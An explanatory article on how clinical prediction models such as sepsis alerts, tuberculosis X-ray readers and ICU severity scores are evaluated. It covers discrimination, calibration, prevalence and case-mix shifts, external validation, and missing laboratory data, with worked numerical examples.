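# How clinical prediction models perform in other hospitals, other countries, and public versus private health systems

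## What a clinical prediction model is and how its accuracy is measured

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained computer program that uses information about a patient to estimate the chance that the patient has a disease now (a diagnostic model) or will have some outcome later (a prognostic model). Doctors and health services use these models to decide who gets a further test, closer monitoring or a treatment. Some models are point scores that a doctor can add up on paper, while others run inside a hospital's record system and recalculate every few minutes. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 10,000 new models are produced each year, few of which reach routine care.

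Every clinical prediction model is built from the data of past patients at particular hospitals, called its development hospitals. A hospital where somebody wants to use the model is called a target hospital. A target hospital may have different patients, machines and record-keeping from the development hospitals, so a model that was accurate where it was developed can be wrong there. Accuracy also has several meanings, and a model can be accurate in one sense but very inaccurate in another.

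### A sepsis alert and an X-ray reader

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software to monitor patients for sepsis. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Modeling for Early Detection of Sepsis in Hospitalized Patients* lists the usual inputs as vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen level) and blood tests such as white cell count, lactate and creatinine. Most models need between five and 20 of these inputs. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the records company Epic Systems and widely used in the United States, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's second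 version was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025.

The first version of Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, the traditional method in this field. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the patient's risk, the x's are the inputs, and the b's are weights that a computer fitted to data from past patients. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the outcome, and b₀, the intercept, sets the general level of risk. Anyone who has the weights can see how each input affects the prediction.

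The second example uses images. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people for tuberculosis in Uganda, in tents near health centres, markets and transport hubs. A program called qXR read each chest X-ray on the spot and gave it a score between 0 and 1. People who scored above a set level gave sputum for a laboratory test. The score is not the probability of testing positive, since only 272 of the 1,148 people with scores of 0.9 or higher (about 24%) did so.

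Programs of this kind use deep learning, in which a network of many layers of simple calculations adjusts its own weights, often millions of them, to fit labelled examples. Training finds the patterns in the pixels that go with the label, so no radiologist has to describe what a tuberculous lung looks like. Deep learning can also use ordinary records. *Development and Validation of Deep-Learning-Based Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Prediction System* describes a system that takes eight vital signs, 13 laboratory values and three demographic items. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline on how to report clinical prediction models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) point out that flexible methods typically yield no simple equation, and that sometimes even the predictors are unclear. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, machine learning has not consistently beaten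 well-built statistical models, at least on tabular records.

### Ranking patients and choosing whom to flag

Of 1,000 imaginary hospital patients, 100 develop sepsis. A model sorts all 1,000 into four groups. The last three columns give the risks that three versions of the model assign to each group.

| Group | Patients | Develop sepsis | Do not | Accurate version | Halved version | Stretched version |
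|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 10 | 490 | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| B | 300 | 30 | 270 | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| C | 150 | 30 | 120 | 20% | 10% | 24% |
| D | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 30% | 92% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% on average | 5% on average | 10% on average |

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC, which some papers call the AUC or c statistic. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with a tie counting as half. The 100 patients with sepsis and 900 without in the table form 90,000 such pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher predicted risk in 63,900 pairs, and the two patients tie in another 17,200 because they are in the same group. The AUROC is therefore (63,900 + 8,600) / 90,000, or about 0.81. Random guessing would give 0.5,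 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

To decide from a ranking which patients a nurse should see, a hospital needs a threshold, a score above which the model raises an alert. With a threshold of 15%, the accurate version of the model flags the 200 patients in groups C and D, 60 of whom develop sepsis.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags: 60 of 100, or 60%.
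- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone: 760 of 900, or 84%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 60 of 200, or 30%.

Lower the threshold to 8% and group B joins the flagged patients. Sensitivity rises to 90%, but specificity drops to 54% and PPV to 18%. The AUROC has not moved, because it sums up the trade between sensitivity and specificity over every possible threshold. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve is a plot of that trade.)

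Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement because it depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Operating more extensively whenever the risk is at least 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. Even perfect risk estimates would therefore not determine whom to treat, and Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUROC is high enough by itself to make a model useful.

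In Uganda, the manufacturer's recommended threshold for qXR was 0.5. Sung and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 95% at that threshold, and 90% and 84% at a threshold of 0.1. People who scored below 0.1 gave no sputum, so the researchers assumed that 0.1% of them would have tested positive. If the true figure were 0.3%, sensitivity at the 0.5 threshold would be 66%, and the AUROC would be 0.83 instead of 0.92. Such a large difference is a reason to check who received the confirming test when reading any accuracy figure.

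A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers judge it once per hospital stay or once per score. A sepsis model produces hundreds of scores during a long stay. For the second version of Epic's model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per score. PPV was 14.5% per stay but about 4% per score, or about 24 false alerts for every true one. Two hospitals could therefore report very different results for the same model if they counted differently.

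### Good ranking, wrong risks

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. The accurate version in the table is well calibrated because 30 of the 150 patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop sepsis, and predicted and observed risk also match in every other group.

The halved version puts the patients in the same order, so its AUROC is still 0.81, but it predicts 50 cases where 100 occur. With the threshold at 15%, it flags only group D and finds 30 cases instead of 60. This halves its sensitivity without changing the AUROC. Statisticians check average agreement by dividing observed cases by predicted cases. Here the result is 2, and the ideal is 1. The calibration intercept also measures average agreement. It is ideally 0, and it is positive when a model underestimates risk and negative when it overestimates it.

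In the stretched version the average is right and the individual risks are wrong. Patients in group D see a risk of 92% when their real chance is 60%, while those in group A have ten times the risk the model gives them. The calibration slope picks this up. To find it, a statistician fits

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

to the test patients, and b is the slope. It should be 1. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones; above 1, they are too timid. For the stretched version it is about 0.5. Whether this does harm depends on the threshold. At 15% the stretched version flags the same 200 patients as the accurate one. At 8% it leaves out group B, with its 30 cases.

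Real models can also rank patients well but misestimate their risk. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women from a later study, its AUROC was 0.91 and its slope a respectable 0.93, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than it had predicted. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which an earlier study had tested on 2 million patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham one of 0.776, so they ranked patients about equally well. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. Systematic reviews find that researchers report calibration far less often than discrimination, so much of the published evidence on how models perform in new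 settings does not show whether the predicted risks are accurate.

### Whose patients the test uses

A model nearly always appears accurate when tested on the patients whose data were used to build it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* with data on 20,207 people from a trauma trial. They drew samples of various sizes and built models to predict death within 28 days from four real predictors and ten columns of random noise. The AUROC was 0.815 with all the data, but it ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 when they built models on small samples and tested each one on the same patients. The cause is overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data that will not recur in new patients. Overfitting also tends to push the calibration slope below 1 in new patients.

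Internal validation corrects for this. In cross-validation, the most common method, researchers divide the patients into five or ten parts, train the model on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. This gives a fair estimate of the model's accuracy in new patients of the same kind. It provides little information about accuracy at another hospital, because the test patients were treated in the same wards as the training patients and had their blood tested in the same laboratory. Setting aside a random portion of the records for testing has the same limitation, although papers often describe that portion as independent.

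A harder test uses later patients from the same hospital. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* trained a deep-learning model on patients admitted to a large academic hospital between October 2014 and December 2015, then tested it on 39,786 hospital encounters from March to August 2018. Such a test can reveal the effects of changes in treatment or record-keeping over time, but the hospital and most of its conditions stay the same.

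External validation tests the finished model on patients from hospitals, regions or countries that supplied none of its training data. *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more broadly, to include tests on later patients at the same hospital and on patients from a different clinical context, such as children for a model built on adults. The narrower meaning is more useful to a target hospital, which needs to know how the model performs in a new place. One successful validation does not guarantee later accuracy, because populations and care keep changing. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* notes that the test is stronger the more the new patients differ from the original ones.

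Some studies don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own past patients. AUROCs ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The alert threshold needed to detect 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital could not safely adopt another's threshold. Because the study compared four locally tuned versions, each tested on later patients in the same health system, its results cannot show how the model would have performed without local tuning.

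### Three ways the data can differ

A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. Let x be the model's inputs, such as vital signs or an X-ray, and y the outcome. P(x) is then the mix of patients, P(y) is the share who have the outcome, and P(y|x) is the chance of the outcome in a patient with given inputs. In the table of 1,000 patients, P(x) is given by the sizes of the four groups. P(y), the share who develop sepsis, is 10% overall, and P(y|x) is 2%, 10%, 20% or 60%, depending on the group. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) uses changes in these three quantities to explain why models fail elsewhere.

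Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of patient characteristics. It occurs when a model built on adults is used on children, or when a specialist hospital's model is used on the milder cases at a local clinic. If patients with the same findings still have the same risk, a well-calibrated model remains calibrated, but its AUROC can rise or fall because the new patients are easier or harder to tell apart, as van Amsterdam (2024) shows in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*.

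A change in P(y), called prior probability shift, means that the outcome is more or less common. If people with the outcome have the same mix of characteristics as before, and so do people without it, the model still ranks patients equally well, but the risks it predicts are too low where the outcome is more common and too high where it is less common.

A change in P(y|x), or concept shift, means that the same findings now imply a different risk. For example, vaccination and new variants changed the risk associated with a given set of Covid-19 symptoms. The model can then rank patients incorrectly and miscalculate their risks, and estimating the new relation requires data from local patients whose outcomes are known.

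These three changes often occur together. If a disease becomes rarer but patients who have it show the same symptoms as before, a fever becomes weaker evidence of it, so P(y|x) changes along with P(y). Wan and colleagues describe a model for blood clots in the deep veins that was built on patients in secondary care and then tested in primary care, where fewer patients have a clot. Its sensitivity and specificity both fell. A change in P(y) alone would not have affected either, so the patients with clots, or those without, must also have differed between the two settings.

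## Differences in patients and in how common the disease is

A model can perform differently at two hospitals because they see different patients, even when the disease behaves the same way in both and their laboratories and record systems are identical. A specialist centre receives patients whom other doctors already suspect of having a disease, so the disease is more common there than in a screening programme, which tests people who mostly feel well. Differences in prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease) and in case mix (the make-up of a hospital's patients) change PPV, predicted risks and AUROC, and much of the change can be predicted with simple arithmetic.

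### What an alert means at 5% and at 70% prevalence

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80% at two hospitals, each with 10,000 patients. The share of patients who have the disease is 5% at one hospital and 70% at the other.

| | 5% prevalence | 70% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 7,000 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 425 | 5,950 |
| Flagged, without it | 1,900 | 600 |
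| Not flagged, with the disease | 75 | 1,050 |
| Not flagged, without it | 7,600 | 2,400 |
| PPV | 425 / 2,325 = 18% | 5,950 / 6,550 = 91% |
| Negative predictive value | 7,600 / 7,675 = 99% | 2,400 / 3,450 = 70% |

Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the disease. At the first hospital, most alerts are false, but a doctor can trust a negative result. At the second, nearly every alert is correct, but three in ten unflagged patients have the disease. Researchers who took a British Covid-19 model to hospitals in Vietnam faced a gap of roughly this size.

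The general formula follows from the rows of the table:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the share of all patients who are ill and flagged. The denominator adds the share who are healthy and flagged, which grows as the disease gets rarer because there are more healthy people to flag by mistake. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* therefore advises against comparing two tests' predictive values unless both come from populations with the same prevalence.

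A medical imaging competition on Barrett's oesophagus shows how large the effect can be. This change in the lining of the gullet occasionally leads to cancer, so doctors inspect it regularly with a camera. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 teams submitted programs to find early cancerous changes in more than 26,000 test images. About 12% of the images showed such changes, whereas the organisers expected about one abnormal image for every 100 normal ones in real surveillance. The winning program had an AUROC of 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the abnormal images, its PPV was 32% on the full test set (about two false alarms for each true one) but 3.5% (about 28 false alarms for each true one) when the organisers resampled the images to the realistic ratio.

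The formula accounts for nearly all of this drop. At 12% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, a PPV of 32% implies a specificity of about 73%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV falls to 3.3% when there is one abnormal image per 100 normal ones.

### Correcting a predicted risk for local prevalence

A model that gives each patient a risk has the same problem, because the prevalence at the development hospital is built into its predictions. The correction is easiest in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% risk means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. For a patient with findings x, Bayes' theorem gives

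odds of disease given x = [P(x | disease) / P(x | no disease)] × prevalence odds

The part in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common these findings are in people with the disease than in people without it. Now assume that patients with the disease look the same at both hospitals, and that patients without it do too. The likelihood ratio is then the same at both. Dividing the target hospital's equation by the development hospital's removes it and leaves

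new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

A model built where prevalence was 5% might predict a 20% risk for a patient at a hospital where prevalence is 20%. The prevalence odds were 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053 at the original site and are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 at the new hospital, which is 4.75 times higher. Multiplying the patient's predicted odds, which are also 0.25, by 4.75 gives corrected odds of 1.19, or a risk of 1.19 / 2.19, about 54%. A doctor who acts on risks above 30% would miss this patient by using the uncorrected figure.

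Prevalence is four times higher here, so the correction multiplies each patient's odds by 4.75. Multiplying each risk by four instead would turn 20% into 80% and 60% into an impossible 240%, whereas the odds correction turns 60% into 88%. In a logistic regression, the correction adds the natural logarithm of 4.75, about 1.56, to the intercept and leaves the other weights unchanged. The ranking of patients stays the same, so the AUROC does not change.

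Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested these effects on 30 public medical image tasks, including X-rays, eye photographs and microscope slides. They trained a network for each task and tested it on images with every class equally common. Then they resampled a separate set of images until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. As the classes became less balanced, calibration worsened and thresholds tuned on the balanced images were no longer the best, but AUROC stayed reliable. A correction that used only the new prevalences, with no new labelled images, kept the calibration error close to zero, and it still worked when those prevalences were slightly wrong.

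However, Godau and colleagues created the shift by resampling images from the same sources, so neither diseased nor healthy patients looked any different after it. Their experiment shows that the correction works when its assumption holds, but not how often the assumption holds between real hospitals.

### When prevalence is higher because patients have more risk factors

An outcome is sometimes more common at one hospital because its patients differ in ways the model already includes. For example, a model might predict the risk of a heart attack over the next ten years from age and diabetes. A diabetes clinic will have more heart attacks than a general practice, but a 60-year-old with diabetes may have the same risk in both places. If so, the model's predictions are already right, and the odds correction would count the extra risk twice.

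Van Amsterdam explains the difference by the direction of cause and effect. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the findings, as a stroke causes the changes on a brain scan, so a new case mix changes how many patients have the disease and should affect calibration. In prognosis, patients' characteristics usually cause the outcome, so a new case mix changes how many patients have each characteristic and should affect AUROC.

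Van Amsterdam tested part of this theory using a public database of heart-disease models with 1,170 external validations. The change in AUROC between the original study and the validation varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1), as the theory predicts. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the database had no usable calibration figures. The two categories are also cruder than the theory requires, because many diagnostic models include causes of the disease, such as age, as well as its symptoms.

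The theory can still help a hospital interpret a validation. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports on a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Its AUROC was 0.708 in the development patients and 0.718 in 100 patients elsewhere, where the complication was less common. This is weak evidence that the AUROC is stable, because only 25 of the 100 patients had the complication and the confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 0.83. The calibration slope in these patients was 1.13, close to the ideal of 1, but the calibration intercept was −1.04, so the real odds were about 35% of the predicted odds. Since this is a prognostic model, if its predictions had been right for each kind of patient, a different mix of the characteristics it uses should not have caused such an error. A more likely cause is a difference between the two groups that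 the model's predictors don't capture.

### When patients arrive later and sicker

The odds correction also fails if people with the disease at the target hospital differ from those in the data used to develop the model. This is likely where patients live far from care or cannot afford an early visit, because their disease is more advanced by the time they arrive.

Suppose the patient with a 20% risk has a slight fever and a mildly abnormal blood test. At the development hospital, 47.5% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it have this combination, a likelihood ratio of 4.75. At the target hospital, most people with the disease arrive with severe signs, so only 19% of them have the mild combination. The share among people without the disease is still 10%, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.9. At 20% prevalence, the patient's odds are 1.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, a risk of 32%. The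 odds correction would have given 54%. For a patient with severe signs, the correction would underestimate the risk, because those signs are more common among people with the disease at the target hospital.

Sensitivity and specificity also change. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains this with diseases defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood glucose for diabetes. Tests make most of their mistakes on people near the cut-off. If most people with the disease are far above it, the test finds nearly all of them, so its sensitivity is high. Where the disease is rarer and milder, more of the people who have it are just above the cut-off, so sensitivity is lower. Specificity is usually higher there because most healthy people are well below the cut-off.

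In their example, a family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection and expects 10% of patients to be infected. One imaginary study of the test includes 40 patients with an infection from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 people without one from its orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, which would give a PPV of 78% in the doctor's practice. A second study tests the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, for a PPV of 50%. Adjusting the first study's results for prevalence would therefore still leave the doctor far too confident in a positive result.

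Real tests show the same pattern, though not always. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about a third of which had a statistically significant link between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point rise in prevalence. Severity also mattered in the Barrett's competition. In the example images from Jaspers and colleagues, all 11 programs detected the more advanced lesions, but most programs missed the very subtle ones. A hospital that sees mainly advanced cases could therefore measure a high sensitivity for a program that would miss many early cancers in a screening clinic.

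### Why AUROC falls when patients are more alike

Ranking patients by risk is easier when they differ a lot. A model that relies heavily on age will separate high-risk from low-risk patients well in a general hospital and poorly in a ward where everyone is over 80, even if it describes the effect of age perfectly.

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived a formula for this effect. Let each patient's score be the log-odds of the predicted risk. Assume that the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in patients with the outcome, with mean μ₁, and another in patients without it, with mean μ₀, and that both have the same standard deviation σ. Pick one patient from each group at random. The difference between their scores is also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and standard deviation σ√2. The AUROC is the chance that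 this difference is above zero:

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / (σ√2))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the log-odds of the outcome rise by (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ² for each one-point rise in the score. But the score is itself the log-odds, so if the model is correct this rise must be exactly 1. It follows that μ₁ − μ₀ = σ², and the formula becomes

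AUROC = Φ(σ / √2)

With σ = 1.2, the AUROC is Φ(0.85), or 0.80. With σ = 0.8, it is Φ(0.57), or 0.71. The model is equally correct in both cases and would have a calibration slope of 1. The formula does not include prevalence.

Real scores are never exactly normal, but the formula is accurate enough to be useful. In 9,298 patients admitted to Ontario hospitals with a heart attack, Austin and Steyerberg fitted a model of death within 30 days and found an AUROC of 0.853, while the formula gave 0.855. The formula was less accurate for age alone, giving 0.790 when the observed AUROC was 0.759. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* applies the formula in reverse, to estimate from a published AUROC how much patients' risks varied.

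A hospital that measures a lower AUROC than the developers did therefore needs to know whether its patients are more alike than the developers' patients were or the model's weights are wrong. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) uses a benchmark to distinguish these explanations. It simulates outcomes for the new patients from the model's predicted risks, so that a patient with a 30% predicted risk dies in about 30% of the simulations. The AUROC for these simulated outcomes is what the model would achieve at the new site if all its predictions were right.

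They applied this to a model that uses age, movement and pupil reaction to predict death within six months of a brain injury. The model had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial that supplied its training data, and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. Three of these studies show that similar results can arise in different ways. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the log-odds score across all patients in each study.

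| Study | Spread of scores | AUROC expected if the model is right | AUROC observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development trial | 0.80 | – | 0.71 |
| SLIN | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 1.10 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| APOE | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The observed AUROCs in SLIN and HIT II are almost the same. In SLIN, the patients were more alike than in the development trial, and the model performed about as well as it could have if its predicted risks were correct. In HIT II, the patients varied more, so the AUROC should have risen to 0.77. It fell to 0.69 instead, which means the model's weights did not fit those patients. In APOE, the model's three predictors separated patients much better than its predicted risks would suggest.

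An unchanged AUROC can be misleading too. In one of Nieboer and colleagues' simulations, the predictor had a weaker effect in the new population, but patients there varied more. These changes cancelled out, so the AUROC was 0.92 in both populations, although a correct model would have reached 0.96 in the new one. The AUROC of Epic's sepsis model differed across four health systems, which may be partly because patients varied more in some systems than in others.

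### Six groups of surgical patients

If calibration depends on case mix, a model should do best at hospitals whose patients resemble those it was built on. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, tested this on patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The patients came from six academic hospitals: Johns Hopkins and the Cleveland Clinic in the United States, and others in Rotterdam, Yokohama, Clermont-Ferrand and Graz. Five of the hospitals supplied 1,722 patients who had surgery alone, and five supplied 1,523 who also had chemotherapy. Among patients who had surgery alone, the share alive without a recurrence at five years ranged from 22% at Johns Hopkins to 62% in Graz.

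The researchers built models on each hospital's patients, using features such as the number and size of the tumours, and tested them on patients in the same treatment group at each of the other hospitals. They measured calibration error as the average gap between predicted and observed risk, and also measured how much each pair of hospitals' patients differed in features and outcomes. Calibration error tended to be larger when the patients differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. Models from Johns Hopkins had errors below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where about 25% of patients were free of recurrence at five years, but nearly 0.35 in Graz. Testing them only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have missed the larger error.

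The correlations are partly expected, because the measure of difference between hospitals includes the outcome. A model that predicts Johns Hopkins's recurrence rate will be wrong in Graz unless the recorded features explain why patients there do better. The error was nearly 35 percentage points, close to the whole 40-point gap between the two hospitals' outcomes, so the recorded features evidently explained little of that gap. Differences in treatment or in unrecorded features of the tumours are more plausible explanations. The p-values (0.004 and below 0.001) also overstate the certainty, because each correlation is based on 20 pairings of the same five hospitals.

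Even a crude comparison between hospitals helped in choosing among published models. Bertsimas and colleagues compared only the average five-year outcomes of pairs of hospitals, and the difference correlated with calibration error at 0.80 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. In the surgery-alone group, the model from the most similar hospital always had the lowest or second-lowest error. But well-calibrated models were not always useful. Models from Graz were well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, yet they gave nearly everyone a risk between about 20% and 45%, and using them to decide on chemotherapy was barely better than treating everybody.

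The study also tested whether models would perform better in other hospitals if training gave more weight to patients whose risks were typical of those in a published meta-analysis. The weighting improved average calibration for three of the five surgery-alone hospitals and four of the five chemotherapy hospitals, but had almost no effect on how well the models ranked patients by risk.

### Weighing test results by patient similarity

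Comparing whole hospitals hides the differences between patients within each hospital. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose measuring how closely each patient at a new hospital resembles the patients used to develop the model, then reporting the model's accuracy separately for similar and dissimilar patients.

One measure of how unusual a patient is uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. The network is trained on the patients used to develop the prediction model, so it reconstructs similar records well and unusual ones badly. A larger error therefore indicates a more unusual patient. The model's developers could share the trained network with other hospitals without sharing any patient records.

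Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried the method on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter, of whom 3.3% died within 30 days. They built a logistic regression on data from four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital had been the test site once. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Lower scores mean better predictions.

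In four of the five tests, the model's score at the new hospital differed from its score in held-out patients at the development hospitals. The researchers then gave more weight to new patients who resembled the development patients. The gap shrank or vanished at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, so the model still worked there for the kind of patient it was built on. This result is more useful to the development hospitals than to a new hospital, which has to treat all of its patients. The researchers therefore also split each hospital's patients into similar and dissimilar groups, counting as dissimilar anyone more unusual than 90% of the development patients. The model scored clearly worse in the dissimilar group at all five hospitals. That group was small at Hospitals 2 and 3, where doctors could withhold predictions for those few patients, and large at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, where the model would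 need changing.

The Brier score may exaggerate this contrast. Even a perfect model has an expected score of p(1 − p) for patients with a risk of p, which is 0.03 at a 3% risk and 0.09 at a 10% risk. If unusual patients die more often, their scores will be worse however good the model is. This effect does not explain the differences in AUROC between the groups, but AUROC depends on how much the patients in each group vary.

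Weighting raised the death rate at Hospital 5 only from 2.7% to 2.8%, still below the 3.4% at the other four hospitals. Patients there therefore seem to have had a lower risk of dying than patients with the same recorded characteristics elsewhere, and matching on those characteristics cannot correct for that difference.

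## Differences in tests, records and the definition of the outcome

Two patients with identical records at different hospitals can have different risks because the same entry can mean different things. A missing blood test result can mean that a doctor saw no reason to order the test, or that the hospital couldn't run it. Hospitals can also record the same measurement in different units. The outcome a model predicts can also depend on the hospital. For example, whether a patient is admitted depends partly on whether a bed is free.

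### When a missing result counts as a normal one

Intensive-care units use severity scores to estimate each patient's chance of dying and to compare their death rates with those of other units. APACHE II (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), one of the most widely used, gives points for how far 12 measurements, including blood pressure, arterial oxygen and creatinine, are from normal in the first 24 hours. By convention, a missing measurement scores zero, the same as a normal one.

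The convention of treating missing results as normal is reasonable where doctors can easily get any test they want. *Performance of critical care prognostic scoring systems in low and middle-income countries* (Haniffa, Isaam and colleagues, 2018) reviewed evaluations of these scores, including two Brazilian studies in which more than half the patients had no bilirubin result. Every patient with jaundice, the visible sign of high bilirubin, had a result, so the missing values were probably close to normal.

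Where a hospital cannot run a test, very sick patients have blanks too. The effect is easy to see in TropICS (Tropical Intensive Care Score), a short logistic regression that Haniffa, Mukaka and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Simplified prognostic model for critically ill patients in resource limited settings*. It predicts death in the intensive-care unit. Take an imaginary patient who has not had emergency surgery and who has failing kidneys and anaemia, so that blood urea is high and haemoglobin is low. The last two columns show what happens if the laboratory is closed and a doctor fills in normal values. (The Glasgow Coma Scale rates consciousness from 3 to 15, where 15 is fully alert.)

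| Input | Weight | Real value | Adds to log-odds | Value entered | Adds to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | – | – | 0.588 | – | 0.588 |
| Breaths per minute | 0.005 | 30 | 0.150 | 30 | 0.150 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.002 | 100 | 0.200 | 100 | 0.200 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale | −0.150 | 12 | −1.800 | 12 | −1.800 |
| Blood urea (mg/dL) | 0.006 | 150 | 0.900 | 30 | 0.180 |
| Haemoglobin (g/dL) | −0.098 | 8 | −0.784 | 14 | −1.372 |
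| Total | | | −0.746 | | −2.054 |
| Risk of death | | | 32% | | 11% |

The patient is equally ill in both cases, but the predicted risk is about two-thirds lower when the laboratory is closed. At a threshold of 18%, which the TropICS study found best, the score would flag this patient only if the laboratory was open.

Missing blood tests also distort comparisons between hospitals. These usually rely on the standardised mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths that occurred divided by the number the score predicted. If a unit treats 100 patients like this one, about 32 die. When the missing results are filled in as normal, the score predicts only 11 deaths, and the ratio is 2.8. The unit appears to lose nearly three times as many patients as it should, although its only shortcoming is the lack of blood tests.

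Researchers can avoid the assumption by leaving out patients with missing data, but those patients may differ from the rest. A Turkish study in the review left out 178 patients (21%) for this reason, and injuries and poisonings were more common among them than among the patients it kept. Multiple imputation keeps every patient by filling each gap with a plausible value based on the patient's other results. A computer does this many times to reflect the uncertainty, then averages the predictions.

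Rashan, Püttmann and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model*, used both methods when they applied APACHE II to 243,346 admissions in the Dutch intensive-care registry and 147,495 in a network of registries in Africa and Asia. They entered normal values for missing Dutch results, presuming that doctors had skipped tests they expected to be normal. In the African and Asian data, a missing result could mean that the hospital lacked the resources for the test, so they used multiple imputation. These are judgements about whole health systems, and there are probably exceptions in both.

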